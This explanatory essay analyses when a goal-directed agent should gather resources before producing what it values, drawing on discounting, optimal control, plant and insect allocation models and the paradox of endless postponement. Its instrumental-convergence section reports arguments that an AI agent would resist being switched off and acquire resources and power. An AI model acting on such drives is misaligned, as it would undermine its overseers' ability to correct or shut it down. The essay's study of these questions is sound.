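# When a goal-directed agent should gather resources before producing what it values, and how discounting decides the matter

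## The choice between producing now and expanding first

An agent that values some product for its own sake can turn its resources into that product at once, or use them to gain more resources and make a larger amount later. A farmer faces this choice when deciding whether the household should eat a sack of grain or sow it, and economists study it under the headings of saving and investment. In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), the usual example is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical system that acts to bring about as many paperclips as possible. According to Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first described it in 2003. Writers use paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a system, and because the goal provokes less emotion than curing cancer or winning wars.

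Suppose a paperclip maximizer can either make paperclips now or develop better ways to gather resources. Better gathering leads to more paperclips in the long run, so it chooses to gather. The same reasoning holds at every later choice, however large its stock has grown, so it never makes a paperclip. A reader raised this problem in the comments on Kuhn's *A critique of effective altruism* (2013), an essay on the movement that applies evidence and reason to doing good. The comment answered another reader's argument that, a hundred million years from now, handing out malaria nets will hardly look like the most important thing anyone did in this period.

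Suppose the agent owns a tonne of steel wire, enough for a million one-gram paperclips, and reinvestment adds about 10% a year. Producing now gives a million paperclips, waiting a year gives 1.1 million, and waiting ten years gives 2.7 million. Waiting another year would always give more, but an agent that always waits never makes any paperclips, so it would have done better to produce at the start.

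A commenter proposed exponential discounting as the solution. If the agent values a paperclip less by a fixed proportion for each year it is delayed, it can weigh that loss against its returns on investment and decide when to stop investing. One reply was that an agent's goal can't be adjusted in this way. Absurd results from a planning method are a reason to fix the method, not to replace the goal with one that is easier to calculate with. Likewise, anyone predicting an agent's behavior has to find out whether it discounts rather than assume that it does.

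Another reply was that the decision depends on how fast resources grow, and discounting only raises the growth rate needed to make waiting worthwhile. An agent that does not discount will wait for any growth, whereas one that discounts at 5% a year will wait if its resources grow at 10% and produce at once if they grow at 3%. Discounting therefore resolves the puzzle only for agents whose discount rate exceeds their growth rate. Another commenter doubted the puzzle's assumption that growth never slows, arguing that the agent will eventually meet a barrier, perhaps an ocean or the edge of a galaxy. It must then divide its resources between making paperclips, risking an expedition across, and finding out whether the expedition is worthwhile.

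### Terms and rates

The table lists the terms needed to analyze the choice precisely. Its yearly rates compound continuously, so resources growing at rate g multiply by e^(gt) in t years.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | What the agent values for its own sake | A million paperclips |
| Resources | Whatever the agent can turn into output or into more resources, including matter, money, computing power and influence | The tonne of wire that would make those paperclips |
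| Growth rate (g) | The yearly rate at which reinvested resources multiply | At 10%, one tonne becomes 2.7 tonnes in ten years |
| Switching date | The moment at which it becomes best to stop expanding and start producing output | Year 30, for an agent that discounts at 5% and whose resources grow at 10% until year 30 and then stop growing |
| Pure time preference (ρ) | The yearly rate at which the agent cares less about output merely because it comes later | At 3%, a paperclip 23 years away counts for half |
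| Discount factor (γ) | The same idea in steps: a reward one step later counts γ times as much | At 0.95, a paperclip two steps away counts for 0.90 |
| Hazard rate (h) | The yearly rate at which the agent risks being destroyed, shut down, replaced or robbed | At 2%, the agent has an even chance of lasting 35 years |
| Effective discount rate | Pure time preference plus hazard rate, ρ + h | 3% and 2% make 5% |
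| Effective horizon | How far ahead the agent looks before the remaining future carries little weight | At an effective rate of 5%, the first 60 years carry 95% of the weight of a steady yearly output |
| Myopia | Giving no weight, or almost none, to results beyond a short horizon | At γ = 0.1, the agent prefers one paperclip now to nine a step later |

Economists mostly describe discounting with a rate of pure time preference, ρ, and machine learning researchers mostly use a discount factor, γ. If a step lasts one year, γ = e^(−ρ) and ρ = −ln γ, so a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a pure time preference of 5.1% a year, and a factor of 0.99 to 1.0%. For steps of another length, ρ is −ln γ divided by the length of the step in years. A discount factor therefore indicates how patient an agent is only if the length of a step is known. A factor of 0.999 amounts to 0.1% a year with yearly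 steps, which is extremely patient, but to about 37% a year with daily steps.

The effective horizon has no natural cutoff, because the weight of the future fades gradually. A common shorthand is one divided by the effective discount rate, or 1/(1 − γ) when counting in steps. At 5% a year this gives 20 years, although the first 20 years carry only 63% of the total weight of a steady output. The shorthand is also based on steady output, so if waiting makes the eventual output much larger, results far past the horizon can still decide what the agent does today.

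### Three meanings of discounting

Suppose the agent can have a tonne of wire now or slightly more next year, and it takes the wire now. It might care less about later paperclips, doubt that it will still be there next year to collect the wire, or have a use for the wire in the meantime, such as building more machines. All three reasons are called discounting, but the first two favour producing now, while the third favours expanding first.

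Pure time preference is part of the agent's goal, so it would remain even if the agent were certain to survive and had nothing to invest in. Rates that look modest over a year become severe over long periods. With a factor of 0.95 a year, one unit of output now outweighs 168 units a century later, and after four centuries the ratio is about 800 million to one. Many people who accept 5% as an interest rate would not accept that these ratios describe what they value, and some therefore reject pure time preference on moral grounds while seeing nothing wrong with interest. We don't need to settle the moral question to forecast what an agent will do, because the forecast depends on whether the agent has such a preference and how strong it is.

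An agent's risk of not surviving depends on its circumstances. An agent with a hazard rate of 2% may care just as much about a paperclip in year 35 as about one today, but it has only an even chance of being there to make it. In the simplest case, where paperclips already made outlast the agent and no more are made once it is gone, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht). Multiplying this by e^(−ρt), the weight the agent gives to output at that date, yields e^(−(ρ+h)t), so the two rates add. The agent can often lower its hazard rate, for instance by spending resources on defences, whereas its pure time preference is part of what it wants.

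The return forgone determines how much future wire is worth in terms of present wire. If wire can be reinvested at 10% a year, a tonne due next year is worth only about 0.9 tonnes today, because 0.9 tonnes in hand would grow to about a tonne by then. This discount applies to resources and doesn't change the value of paperclips. It also favours delaying production, because an agent that turns wire into paperclips gives up the return on that wire. A preference for early wire therefore need not reflect impatience. Even an agent with no pure time preference and no fear of destruction would want wire early, so that it could reinvest it and make its paperclips later.

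Mixing these up leads to two mistakes. One is to infer an agent's time preference from its eagerness for money, computing power or anything else it could reinvest. A cleaner test would be to let the agent choose when to receive finished output that it cannot melt down or sell, with delivery guaranteed at either date. The other mistake is to add the growth rate to the agent's discount rate as though both were reasons to hurry, when growth is the reason to wait.

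### What instrumental convergence leaves open

So far the example has assumed that resources are useful to the agent. This assumption rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give reasons to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show “drives”, meaning tendencies that remain unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk the same year, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal, including chess. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the thesis more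 carefully. He argued that certain means would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

That claim is about usefulness and does not settle how long an agent should keep gathering. Omohundro comes closest to addressing timing when he remarks that a system that improves its own algorithms performs better from then on. This is a reason to invest early, but whether to invest for ten years or a thousand depends on how much each further improvement adds and what the agent loses by waiting for it.

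Bostrom lists conditions under which investment is not worthwhile. A very high discount rate strongly discourages developing new technology. Agents without an easy way to acquire resources, or to convert them into something useful, may gain too little from investing what they have, and a latecomer may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach. As a biological example of a means that loses its use, he cites the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

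Whether an agent should keep acquiring resources is a separate question from when it should produce, as one of Bostrom's notes shows. He imagines an agent that discounts future resources exponentially and that, because nothing travels faster than light, can expand only as some power of time and not by a fixed percentage each year. He argues that such an agent need not ever stop expanding, because discounting shrinks the present value of the resources used to launch another self-replicating probe by the same factor as the present value of what the probe will bring in. This argument concerns only whether one more probe brings in enough to justify launching it, so an agent could go on launching probes forever while turning nearly everything else it owned into paperclips.

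Researchers disagree about how much the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to express them mathematically. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he says the claim may have limited predictive value, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing a good deal about its final goals. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in the strong form needed to show that artificial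 agents would disempower humanity.

These objections don't remove the timing problem, because it assumes much less than the strong thesis. It requires only an agent that can turn present resources into more resources, and those into output. Tarsney's point does affect how to solve the problem, since it means that the solution has to start from the agent's goal.

### The order of work

The goal needs to be stated in enough detail to compare an early result with a late one, because small differences in wording matter. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines value as proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. An early paperclip is then worth slightly more than a late one even without any time preference, because it exists for longer. If the universe had a thousand years left, a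 year's delay would reduce each paperclip's value by a thousandth, which is small compared with a growth rate of 10%. Bostrom points out that even an agent with a limited goal, such as having just 32 paperclips, might keep acquiring resources to count and recount the paperclips if nothing better competed for its efforts.

Once the goal is known, the growth rate and the discount rate can be used to calculate when the agent should switch from expanding to producing. It is also necessary to check that the delay ends. The maximizer's case shows that each postponement can be worthwhile when considered alone, even though an agent that always postpones produces nothing.

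After the first calculation, the date for switching from expansion to production may need to be recalculated to account for hazards and rivals. Both can change the rates used in the calculation, and rivals can also take resources the agent was counting on. The agent might also abandon its plan. It might plan to switch in year 30 but lose patience in year 5, or reach year 30 and prefer to delay production again. The calculated date is a reliable forecast of the agent's behavior only if its later preferences agree with its earlier plan, a property known as time consistency.

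## Working out when to stop expanding

The easiest case to solve is an agent that has no rivals, faces no risk of destruction and knows its deadline, such as the day its owner will collect the paperclips. Mathematicians handle such problems with optimal control theory, which finds the best way to steer a quantity that changes over time.

Suppose the agent owns machines, and each machine can either build more machines or make paperclips. Machines are easier to start with than wire, because a machine is still there after a year of making paperclips and the wire is not. If x is the number of machines and u is the share of them making paperclips, the number of machines grows at the yearly rate

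x′ = g(1 − u)x

and the agent makes ux units of output a year, where one unit is what one machine makes in a year. The share u can be anything from 0 to 1. The agent starts with one machine and wants the largest possible total by its deadline, T.

### Why the best plan has a single switch

A machine that spends a year making paperclips adds one unit of output. If it spends the year building, it adds g new machines, each of which can make s units in the s years left before the deadline, so a year of building is worth about gs units. At 10% growth, that comes to four units when 40 years remain and half a unit when five remain. The two uses are equally good when s = 1/g, which here is ten years before the deadline. Earlier than that, building is worth even more than gs because the new machines can also build machines, which adds to the advantage building already has.

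This comparison comes out the same for every machine, since neither use becomes less rewarding as more machines are assigned to it. The agent should therefore put all its machines to whichever use is better at the time. A new machine is worth steadily less as the deadline approaches, so the better use changes only once. Control theorists call such a switch from one extreme to the other bang-bang control. Biologists have found the same result in models of growing organisms. According to *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants*, a complete switch is always best in models where both growth and reproduction have constant returns, because an organism that starts reproducing early grows more slowly and reproduces less in total.

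The calculation runs backwards from the deadline, when an extra machine is worth nothing because it has no time left to work. The lecture notes *A quick introduction to Optimal Control* (2023) state the general condition that the marginal value of the stock must be zero at the end if there is no binding requirement on the final stock. An agent that had to hand over a minimum number of working machines would need a different condition and might have to build for longer.

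We can check the answer by adding up the output. An agent that builds until year t has e^(gt) machines, and each then works for T − t years, so the total is e^(gt)(T − t). With 10% growth and a deadline of 100 years, switching at year 90 gives about 81,000 units, whereas producing throughout gives 100. An agent that builds until year 100 makes nothing. Switching at year 80 gives about 60,000 units and switching at year 95 about 67,000, which are both less than the maximum but still hundreds of times more than the agent would make by never expanding.

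Neither the starting stock nor the overall length of the project affects how long the final phase should last. If the deadline moves from year 100 to year 200, the switching date moves from year 90 to year 190, and the extra century all goes to expansion. A short deadline can rule out expansion. An agent with five years to work and a growth rate of 10% a year should make paperclips from the first day. Building machines would be worthwhile only if growth exceeded 20% a year.

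### What time preference changes

An agent with pure time preference gives less weight to each later year of a machine's work. Measured at the time the machine starts, s years of output are then worth (1 − e^(−ρs))/ρ units instead of s. Building and producing are equally good when g times this amount equals one, so the final output phase lasts

−ln(1 − ρ/g)/ρ years.

As ρ approaches zero, this becomes 1/g again. If ρ is at least g, no length of time is enough, because even a machine that worked forever would be worth only 1/ρ units, which is at most 1/g. Building is then never better than producing, so the agent should start making paperclips at once.

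The table applies the formula to 10% growth and a deadline of 100 years. Its last column compares the discounted value of the best plan with that of producing from the start.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Final output phase | Switching date | Value relative to producing from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 years | Year 90 | 810 times |
| 1% | 10.5 years | Year 89 | About 500 times |
| 5% | 13.9 years | Year 86 | 37 times |
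| 9% | 25.6 years | Year 74 | 1.9 times |
| 9.9% | 46.5 years | Year 53 | 1.04 times |
| 10% or more | 100 years | Year 0 | 1 (the plans are the same) |

Most changes in the discount rate have little effect on when the agent should stop expanding. An agent that discounts at 5% values output in year 100 less than 1% as much as output today, yet it should switch to production only four years earlier than an agent that doesn't discount at all. The best switching date changes quickly only when ρ is close to g, and by then choosing the right date adds little value. At a discount rate of 9.9%, the agent should still expand for about half a century, but it would lose only 4% of the value by never expanding.

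A rough estimate of ρ is enough to forecast the agent's behavior when ρ is well below g. When the two are close, a small error in either rate, or a minor consideration outside the model, could make the forecast wrong. An observer who sees an agent still expanding in year 50 can infer only that its time preference is below about 9.9%.

### When each paperclip counts for as long as it lasts

So far, each paperclip has counted the same no matter when the agent made it. Under LessWrong's definition of the goal, a paperclip's value is proportional to how long it exists. If the deadline is also the end of the universe, a paperclip made with s years left is worth s paperclip-years. A machine that makes paperclips at a rate of one a year for all s years produces s²/2 paperclip-years, because its first paperclip lasts the full s years and its last one hardly any time.

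Building is now worth gs²/2 and producing is worth s, so the two are equal when s = 2/g. The final phase doubles to 20 years, so the agent switches to producing at year 80. It ends with about 596,000 paperclip-years, compared with 405,000 if it had switched at year 90.

Two agents that both "maximize paperclips" can switch from expanding to making paperclips a decade apart, even if they are equally patient and own the same things. This gap does not shrink if the universe lasts longer. Making a paperclip a year later reduces its value very little while the end is far off, but each agent makes its decision near the end, when a year is a large part of the time left.

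### When more output is worth less

Many goals have diminishing returns, meaning each additional unit adds less value than the one before. The effect on the plan depends on whether returns diminish with total output or with the output in each year.

If the agent cares about the total number of paperclips ever made, but values the millionth less than the first, it should follow the same plan as before, as long as it doesn't discount and faces no uncertainty. More paperclips are still better, so the plan that makes the most is still the best. The agent needs a different plan if it values each year's output separately and with diminishing returns. For example, if it wants people to eat well every year, a feast in year 100 doesn't make up for 99 years of hunger.

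Economists usually analyze this case with resources that the agent uses up, as when a household eats grain it could have sown. The stock then changes by x′ = gx − c, where c is the yearly output. The best plan follows a rule named after Frank Ramsey, who worked on the problem of how much a nation should save in the 1920s:

growth rate of output = (g − ρ)/η.

Here η measures how quickly returns diminish, so if output is 1% higher, one more unit is worth η% less. The rule follows from what happens when the agent holds back a unit for a year. The unit grows to about 1 + g units, but each counts for less, by ρ because it comes later and by η times the growth of output because the agent will be producing more by then. When the gain g equals the sum of the two losses, the agent can't improve its plan by moving output from one year to the next.

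With 10% growth and 5% time preference, output should rise by 5% a year if η is 1 and by 2.5% if η is 2. The agent produces something every year and gradually produces more, so there is no date when it switches from expanding to producing. If its time preference exceeds its growth rate, it also starts producing at once, but its output falls over time as it runs down the stock.

When η = 1, value is logarithmic, so doubling a year's output always adds the same amount of value. An agent with this goal and no deadline should turn the fraction ρ of its stock into output each year. At 5% time preference it uses 5% of the stock, and with 10% growth the stock still increases by 5% a year. The growth rate doesn't affect the fraction, so an agent whose growth rate jumped from 10% to 50% would still use 5% of its stock. Faster growth gives the agent a reason to save, because saved resources bring in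 more, and an equally strong reason to spend, because it will be richer later.

Even if such an agent is completely patient, it produces early when it has a deadline. Each year it should use its stock divided by the number of years left, which is 1% with 100 years to go and 10% with ten. Over the century, it produces about 2,200 units in total. Converting everything on the last day would have produced 22,000, but the agent would have had no output until then. If the patient agent has no deadline, the formula gives a fraction of zero, which raises the question of whether the delay ever ends.

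Early production therefore doesn't show that an agent is impatient, since its goal may value output in every year. Diminishing returns don't always lead to production from the start. They do when value is logarithmic in each year's output, because a year without output is then infinitely bad. But if the first unit in a year is worth only a finite amount, an agent with fast-growing resources may do best to produce nothing for a while.

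### When growth slows

Resources rarely grow by the same percentage forever. Machines run short of metal, and a colony fills the land it can reach. A standard way to describe this is the logistic curve, in which growth falls in proportion to how much of the available capacity, K, the stock already fills. If the agent again draws its output from the stock, the stock changes by

x′ = gx(1 − x/K) − c.

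The agent should compare its rate of time preference, ρ, with the growth that one more unit of stock would add. For the logistic curve, this marginal growth is g(1 − 2x/K), which falls to zero when the stock reaches half of capacity. While marginal growth is above ρ, leaving a unit in place is better than using it. Once the two are equal, the agent should hold the stock steady and turn all further growth into output.

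With g at 10%, an agent that discounts at 1% should hold its stock at 45% of capacity, and one that discounts at 5% should hold it at 25%. Starting from 1% of capacity, they would reach those levels in about 44 and 35 years. After that, the more patient agent produces about 2.5% of capacity every year and the other about 1.9%. An agent with constant returns to output would produce nothing until it reached its target. One with diminishing returns in each year would aim for the same stock but approach it more slowly, producing along the way.

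The agent should stop expanding when the yearly growth added by one more unit falls to the discount rate. With a 5% discount rate, this happens at 25% of capacity, where an additional unit takes up room that the other units need and so adds only 5% of a unit to total growth each year. An untouched stock of that size still grows by 7.5% a year, so the agent appears to an observer to be stopping too soon. Comparing average growth with the discount rate would put the stopping point at 50% of capacity, twice the correct level.

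A deadline changes the plan again, because the agent has no use for any stock left afterwards. *Elements of Optimal Control Theory*, a set of worked examples, includes a company that may fish a lake for one year and doesn't discount. The lake holds 150,000 fish and has room for 250,000, and the fish multiply at up to 5% a year. The company does best by fishing at the maximum permitted effort all year, which earns a profit of about $2,400. The lake is already more than half full, so leaving extra fish in it would slow the stock's growth, and fish left at the end earn the company nothing. An owner who planned to fish there for decades would at some point have a reason to fish less.

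### Annual plants and the date of the switch

Biologists have compared this theory with living things, because an annual plant faces much the same problem as the agent with machines. As *Mathematical modeling for developmental processes* explains, leaves and roots let a plant grow faster, whereas flowers and fruits contribute nothing to photosynthesis. At the end of the season the plant discards its leaves and roots, and only its seeds survive. Plants that divide their growth well leave more seeds, so over many generations natural selection should bring plants close to the best plan, even though they don't calculate anything.

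Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time*, worked out that plan for a season of known length. The plant should put everything into leaves, stems and roots until 1/g before the end of the season, where g is the growth rate of the whole plant body, and then put everything into seeds. Cohen added a correction for plants that move some of the material in their leaves into their seeds as the season closes. This recycling makes leaves more valuable at the end, so it delays the switch. A paperclip maker that could melt down its machines would have the same reason to wait. If each machine could be turned into as many paperclips as it makes in four years, the final phase would shrink from ten years to six, and the switch would move from year 90 to year 94.

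When growth rates vary with the weather, a plant should flower when the growth rates of all the remaining days add up to one, according to Johansson and Bolmgren's *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?* (2019). With a constant rate, this again means 1/g before the end. The rule requires information about the future, which plants lack. Farmers have long predicted flowering by adding up the warmth since spring. Johansson and Bolmgren found that the two methods agree if every season brings the same total warmth, however it is distributed. If the total varies, the methods shift the flowering date in opposite directions. In a season that is warmer throughout, a plant that waits for a fixed amount of warmth flowers earlier, when it would do better to flower later. For any agent, the right date depends on how much growth is still to come, so a rule based on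 past growth can go wrong whenever conditions change.

The most direct test of the date comes from perennials, which live for several years and store resources over the winter. Iwasa and Cohen had already shown with a model that perennials too should flower 1/g before the end of the season. *Testing a General Theory for Optimal Flowering Time in Deciduous Perennial Plants* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses two earlier experiments in Sweden that raised plants from different latitudes side by side, so that differences in flowering would reflect inheritance and not local weather. The plants came from 15 populations of purple loosestrife and eight of European goldenrod.

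If growth rates were the same everywhere, each extra day in a population's home season should delay flowering by one day. The loosestrife populations' home seasons ranged from 135 to 205 days, so their average flowering dates should have differed by up to 70 days, but they differed by only about three weeks. Park and colleagues then assumed that growth rates change with the length of the home season, as earlier research suggested, and this version predicted flowering far better in both species.

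That is encouraging for the theory but not a strict test. Park and colleagues estimated growth rates from the flowering dates, using a flexible curve with three adjustable parameters, rather than measuring them. The estimates fall within the range that other researchers have measured, but for loosestrife that range runs from below 0.2% to 26% a day, so it excludes very little. A stricter test would measure each population's growth rate first and then predict when it flowers.

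### Insect colonies and the abruptness of the switch

In many species of wasps and bees, a colony lasts for one summer. Workers gather food and raise either more workers or the young queens and males that reproduce. Only the young queens survive the winter, so a colony succeeds by producing as many queens and males as it can before the season ends. Macevicz and Oster published the standard model of this choice in 1976, and *Elements of Optimal Control Theory* works through a version of it. If workers can raise new workers at rate b and die at rate μ, the colony should raise only workers until the time left in the season falls to −ln(1 − μ/b)/μ, and only queens and males after that.

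This is the formula for an agent with time preference, with b in place of g and the death rate in place of ρ. A worker is less likely to be alive on each later day, so its later work counts for less, just as later output does for an agent that discounts. How efficiently workers raise queens and males does not appear in the formula, because it changes the value of a worker and the value of producing at once in the same proportion. Losses that fall equally on resources and finished output also cancel. Johansson and Bolmgren note that a plant that loses leaves and seeds at the same rate should flower on the same date as one that loses neither.

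The first comparisons with real colonies seemed to support the model. The thesis *Optimal time--energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects* puts the switch about one generation before the end of the season and reports that two species of wasp change suddenly from raising workers to raising queens and males. *Elements of Optimal Control Theory* makes the stronger claim that social insects follow the policy closely and switch at nearly the best time. More recently, *Gyne production is regulated by the brood in a social bee* describes bumblebees and social wasps as shifting abruptly.

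Other field studies contradict this picture. Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, list studies of wasps, bumblebees and sweat bees in which colonies shifted gradually from producing workers to producing reproductive offspring. Their best data concern a sweat bee, *Lasioglossum malachurum*, near Würzburg in Germany. In five colonies that researchers observed daily, workers and reproductive offspring overlapped for about 11 days. With the worker death rate and productivity they estimated for this bee, the formula gives a final phase of only about eight days, which is shorter than the overlap alone.

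Biologists usually explained such overlaps in colonies by the unpredictable length of the summer. The argument came from work on plants, where Cohen had found that the switch should be gradual when the length of the season is random, and more gradual the more it varies. King and Roughgarden developed this in *Graded allocation between vegetative and reproductive growth for annual plants* (1982). Their model ranked plans by the geometric mean of their results across years, because a population multiplies from one year to the next and a single year without seeds can end it. Suppose one plant leaves 100 seeds in a long season and four in a short one, while another leaves 50 and 20. If long and short seasons alternate and every seed grows, the first increases 400-fold in two years and the second 1,000-fold, although the first has the higher average. Producing some seeds early means fewer seeds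 in long seasons but reduces the risk of having almost none in short ones.

Uncertainty alone does not produce this result. Amir and Cohen (1990), in *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants*, found that an abrupt switch remains best in a randomly varying environment if natural selection favours the highest expected yield. The geometric mean changes the result because maximising it is equivalent to maximising the average logarithm of each year's yield, so each extra unit of yield in a year counts for less. An agent that wants the largest expected number of paperclips should therefore still switch all at once when it doesn't know its deadline, although the uncertainty will affect when it switches, much as additional discounting would.

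Mitesser and colleagues tested whether uncertain summer length could explain why sweat bee colonies overlap the raising of workers with the raising of queens and males. Field observations near Würzburg suggested an average foraging season of about 50 days, and the researchers estimated from weather and flowering records that its length typically varies by about five days. When they gave every season length within a fixed range the same probability, the best plan was still an abrupt switch, only somewhat earlier. A bell-shaped distribution, which allows for the occasional very short season, led to an overlap of less than five days, under half of what they had observed. Moderate uncertainty has little effect because a colony that switches abruptly will have raised at least a few queens once the final phase has begun, even if the summer ends early. The best plan included a long overlap only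 when season length varied much more. With a fixed range of season lengths, that plan began with a short burst of queens and males, followed by a period of raising workers as well.

Where the switch to reproduction is gradual, Mitesser and colleagues suspect that growth slows in large colonies, or that workers pursue their own interests, for instance by leaving to found nests. Later theory supports the first explanation better than the second. *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* finds that conflict over whether to raise males or queens changes the date of the switch but leaves it abrupt. It also cites earlier models in which a gradual switch is best when productivity does not rise in proportion to colony size. *Twelve fundamental life histories evolving through allocation‐dependent fecundity and survival* reports that diminishing returns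 to reproduction can also make it best for perennial plants to increase their investment in reproduction gradually with age.

The abrupt switch is therefore less certain than the general advice to grow first and produce later. It requires constant returns, and growth and output must compete without helping each other. *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation* (1992) argues that models of annual plants predict separate periods of growth and reproduction because they assume the two are independent. A company that sells its paperclips to pay for new machines would break that assumption, and it could have good reason to start producing on its first day even if it cared only about the total in year 100.

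## Checking that the delay ever ends

Most of the calculations so far worked back from a deadline. Without a deadline, an agent whose resources grow faster than it discounts has no best date to switch from expanding to producing.

Take the agent whose machines can either build more machines or make paperclips, and suppose the machines never wear out. If it builds until year t, it has e^(gt) machines, which then make paperclips forever. Valued from the start, this plan is worth

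e^((g − ρ)t)/ρ units.

With 10% growth and 5% time preference, the discounted value of all production is 20 units if the agent produces from the first day, 33 if it switches to production in year 10, about 3,000 if it switches in year 100 and about 440,000 if it switches in year 200. Switching later is always better, so an agent that keeps acting on this comparison never makes a paperclip.

Setting a very distant deadline doesn't help, because the agent would spend each added year building. Each deadline has a best plan, but the later the deadline, the closer that plan comes to building forever.

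If an agent has no time preference, any plan that eventually starts production yields infinitely many paperclips, so the totals can't rank the plans. Economists can instead use the overtaking criterion, which Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, credits to von Weizsäcker. It compares plans over longer and longer finite periods and ranks one plan above another if it eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. By about year 26, an agent that switches to production in year 20 has overtaken one that switched in year 10, and it stays ahead. Later switching dates therefore still rank higher, so there is still no best date.

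### The same puzzle in other fields

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a simple example of why “immortal agents are lazy”. An agent receives nothing until it acts, and acting at step k brings a single reward of (k − 1)/k. It gets 0.5 for acting at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. If it lives for m steps, it should act at step m. As m grows without limit, so does the best step at which to act, so an agent that lives forever never acts and earns zero, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

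Looking less far ahead does not stop the agent from putting off its reward. Suppose it considers only the current step and the next one. At step 10 it can have a reward of 0.9 now or 0.91 a step later, so it waits, and at step 11 it faces the same kind of choice again. Earlier work on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, began with agents that have a finite lifetime, mainly because the limit for an unlimited lifetime might not exist (Hutter, 2003, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*).

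Philosophers pose this puzzle using a bottle of wine. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the example from a 1983 article by John Pollock. Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever, so when should its owner drink it? The owner has only one bottle and nothing to invest, so the puzzle doesn't depend on compound growth, only on a reward that always increases with waiting.

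In economics the puzzle concerns how much a nation should save. Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), studied a country with an endless future and a population that grows at a constant rate. The country can consume what it makes or add to its capital, and it can later run that capital down in a splurge. If the population grows by 2% a year, delaying the splurge by 35 years lets twice as many people share in it, provided the country invests enough in the meantime to keep capital per person from falling. As Shiell explains, a planner who counts everyone equally always finds it worthwhile to wait for the larger population, so the splurge never comes. Koopmans later called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

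Without discounting, a best plan exists if the planner counts each generation equally, whatever its size. None exists if the planner counts each person equally and the population keeps growing, because later generations then get more weight for being larger. In that case, there can be a best plan only if the planner discounts each person's welfare at least as fast as the population grows. Koopmans concluded that the open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

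Another participant disputed this in the discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, while accepting the mathematics. If time had neither a beginning nor an end, the participant argued, the same reasoning would rule out positive discounting too, at least in an economy that isn't growing. Zero would then be the only possible rate, and people would have no choice about how to value the future. The participant took this to show that the mathematics doesn't restrict what people may prefer. Nor does it restrict what an agent whose conduct we want to forecast may prefer, since the agent may have a goal for which no best plan exists.

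### What the yearly comparison leaves out

When the agent compares producing now with producing next year, it assumes that it will produce next year. If it instead waits again next year, and every year after that, it never produces anything it values.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes the same mistake in a story about a man in purgatory. God offers him two days in heaven if he first spends one day in hell. A day in heaven is as good as a day in hell is bad, so he accepts. At the end of the day in hell, God makes the same offer again. The man accepts every time, so he spends eternity in hell. Each deal looks good by itself, but he should have considered which later deals he would accept.

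Even if the agent corrects the mistake and considers only dates on which it really would switch, it has no best date, because a later one is always better. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that when no option is best, we can only rank the options. Switching in year 100 is better than switching in year 10, and both are better than never switching. So a forecaster can't predict the switching date from the growth rate and the discount rate alone, and also has to find something in the agent's goal or circumstances that ends the delay.

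### Discounting faster than growth

The problem of endless delay never arises for an agent that discounts the future faster than its resources grow, so it is tempting to assume a high discount rate even for agents that don't have one.

Suppose an agent has no time preference and its resources grow at 10% a year. An analyst who assigns it a discount rate of 11% will predict that it starts producing immediately, when it will actually keep expanding. The assumed rate also falsely implies that the agent would rather have one paperclip today than 59,000 in a century. And if better machines raised growth to 20%, the analyst would have to raise the discount rate above 20% to keep the calculation working, even though the agent's goal had not changed.

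Koopmans defended choosing between principles by the results of applying them. That is reasonable for a government deciding how much weight to give future generations or an engineer deciding what goal to build into a machine, but someone forecasting what an existing agent will do can't choose the agent's principles. Choosing a goal for convenience also has a drawback for engineers. Hutter describes discounting by a constant factor as the standard solution, but points out that for any factor, some task will need a longer horizon than it provides.

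Shiell removes the paradox with another change to the planner's goal, which excludes every plan in which consumption per person ever falls. A splurge must end in a fall, so the planner no longer has a reason to save for one, and the best remaining plan raises consumption toward the highest level the country can maintain forever. This goal suits a planner who values sustainability for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer would accept a splurge, so attributing this goal to it would be as mistaken as attributing the 11% discount rate to it.

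### Goals with a ceiling

An agent can delay forever even when the value it can achieve has an upper limit. In Hutter's example, no plan earns more than 1, yet the agent still never acts. The limit does make a reasonable stopping point easy to find, since an agent that acts at step 100 earns at least 99% of what any other plan could earn.

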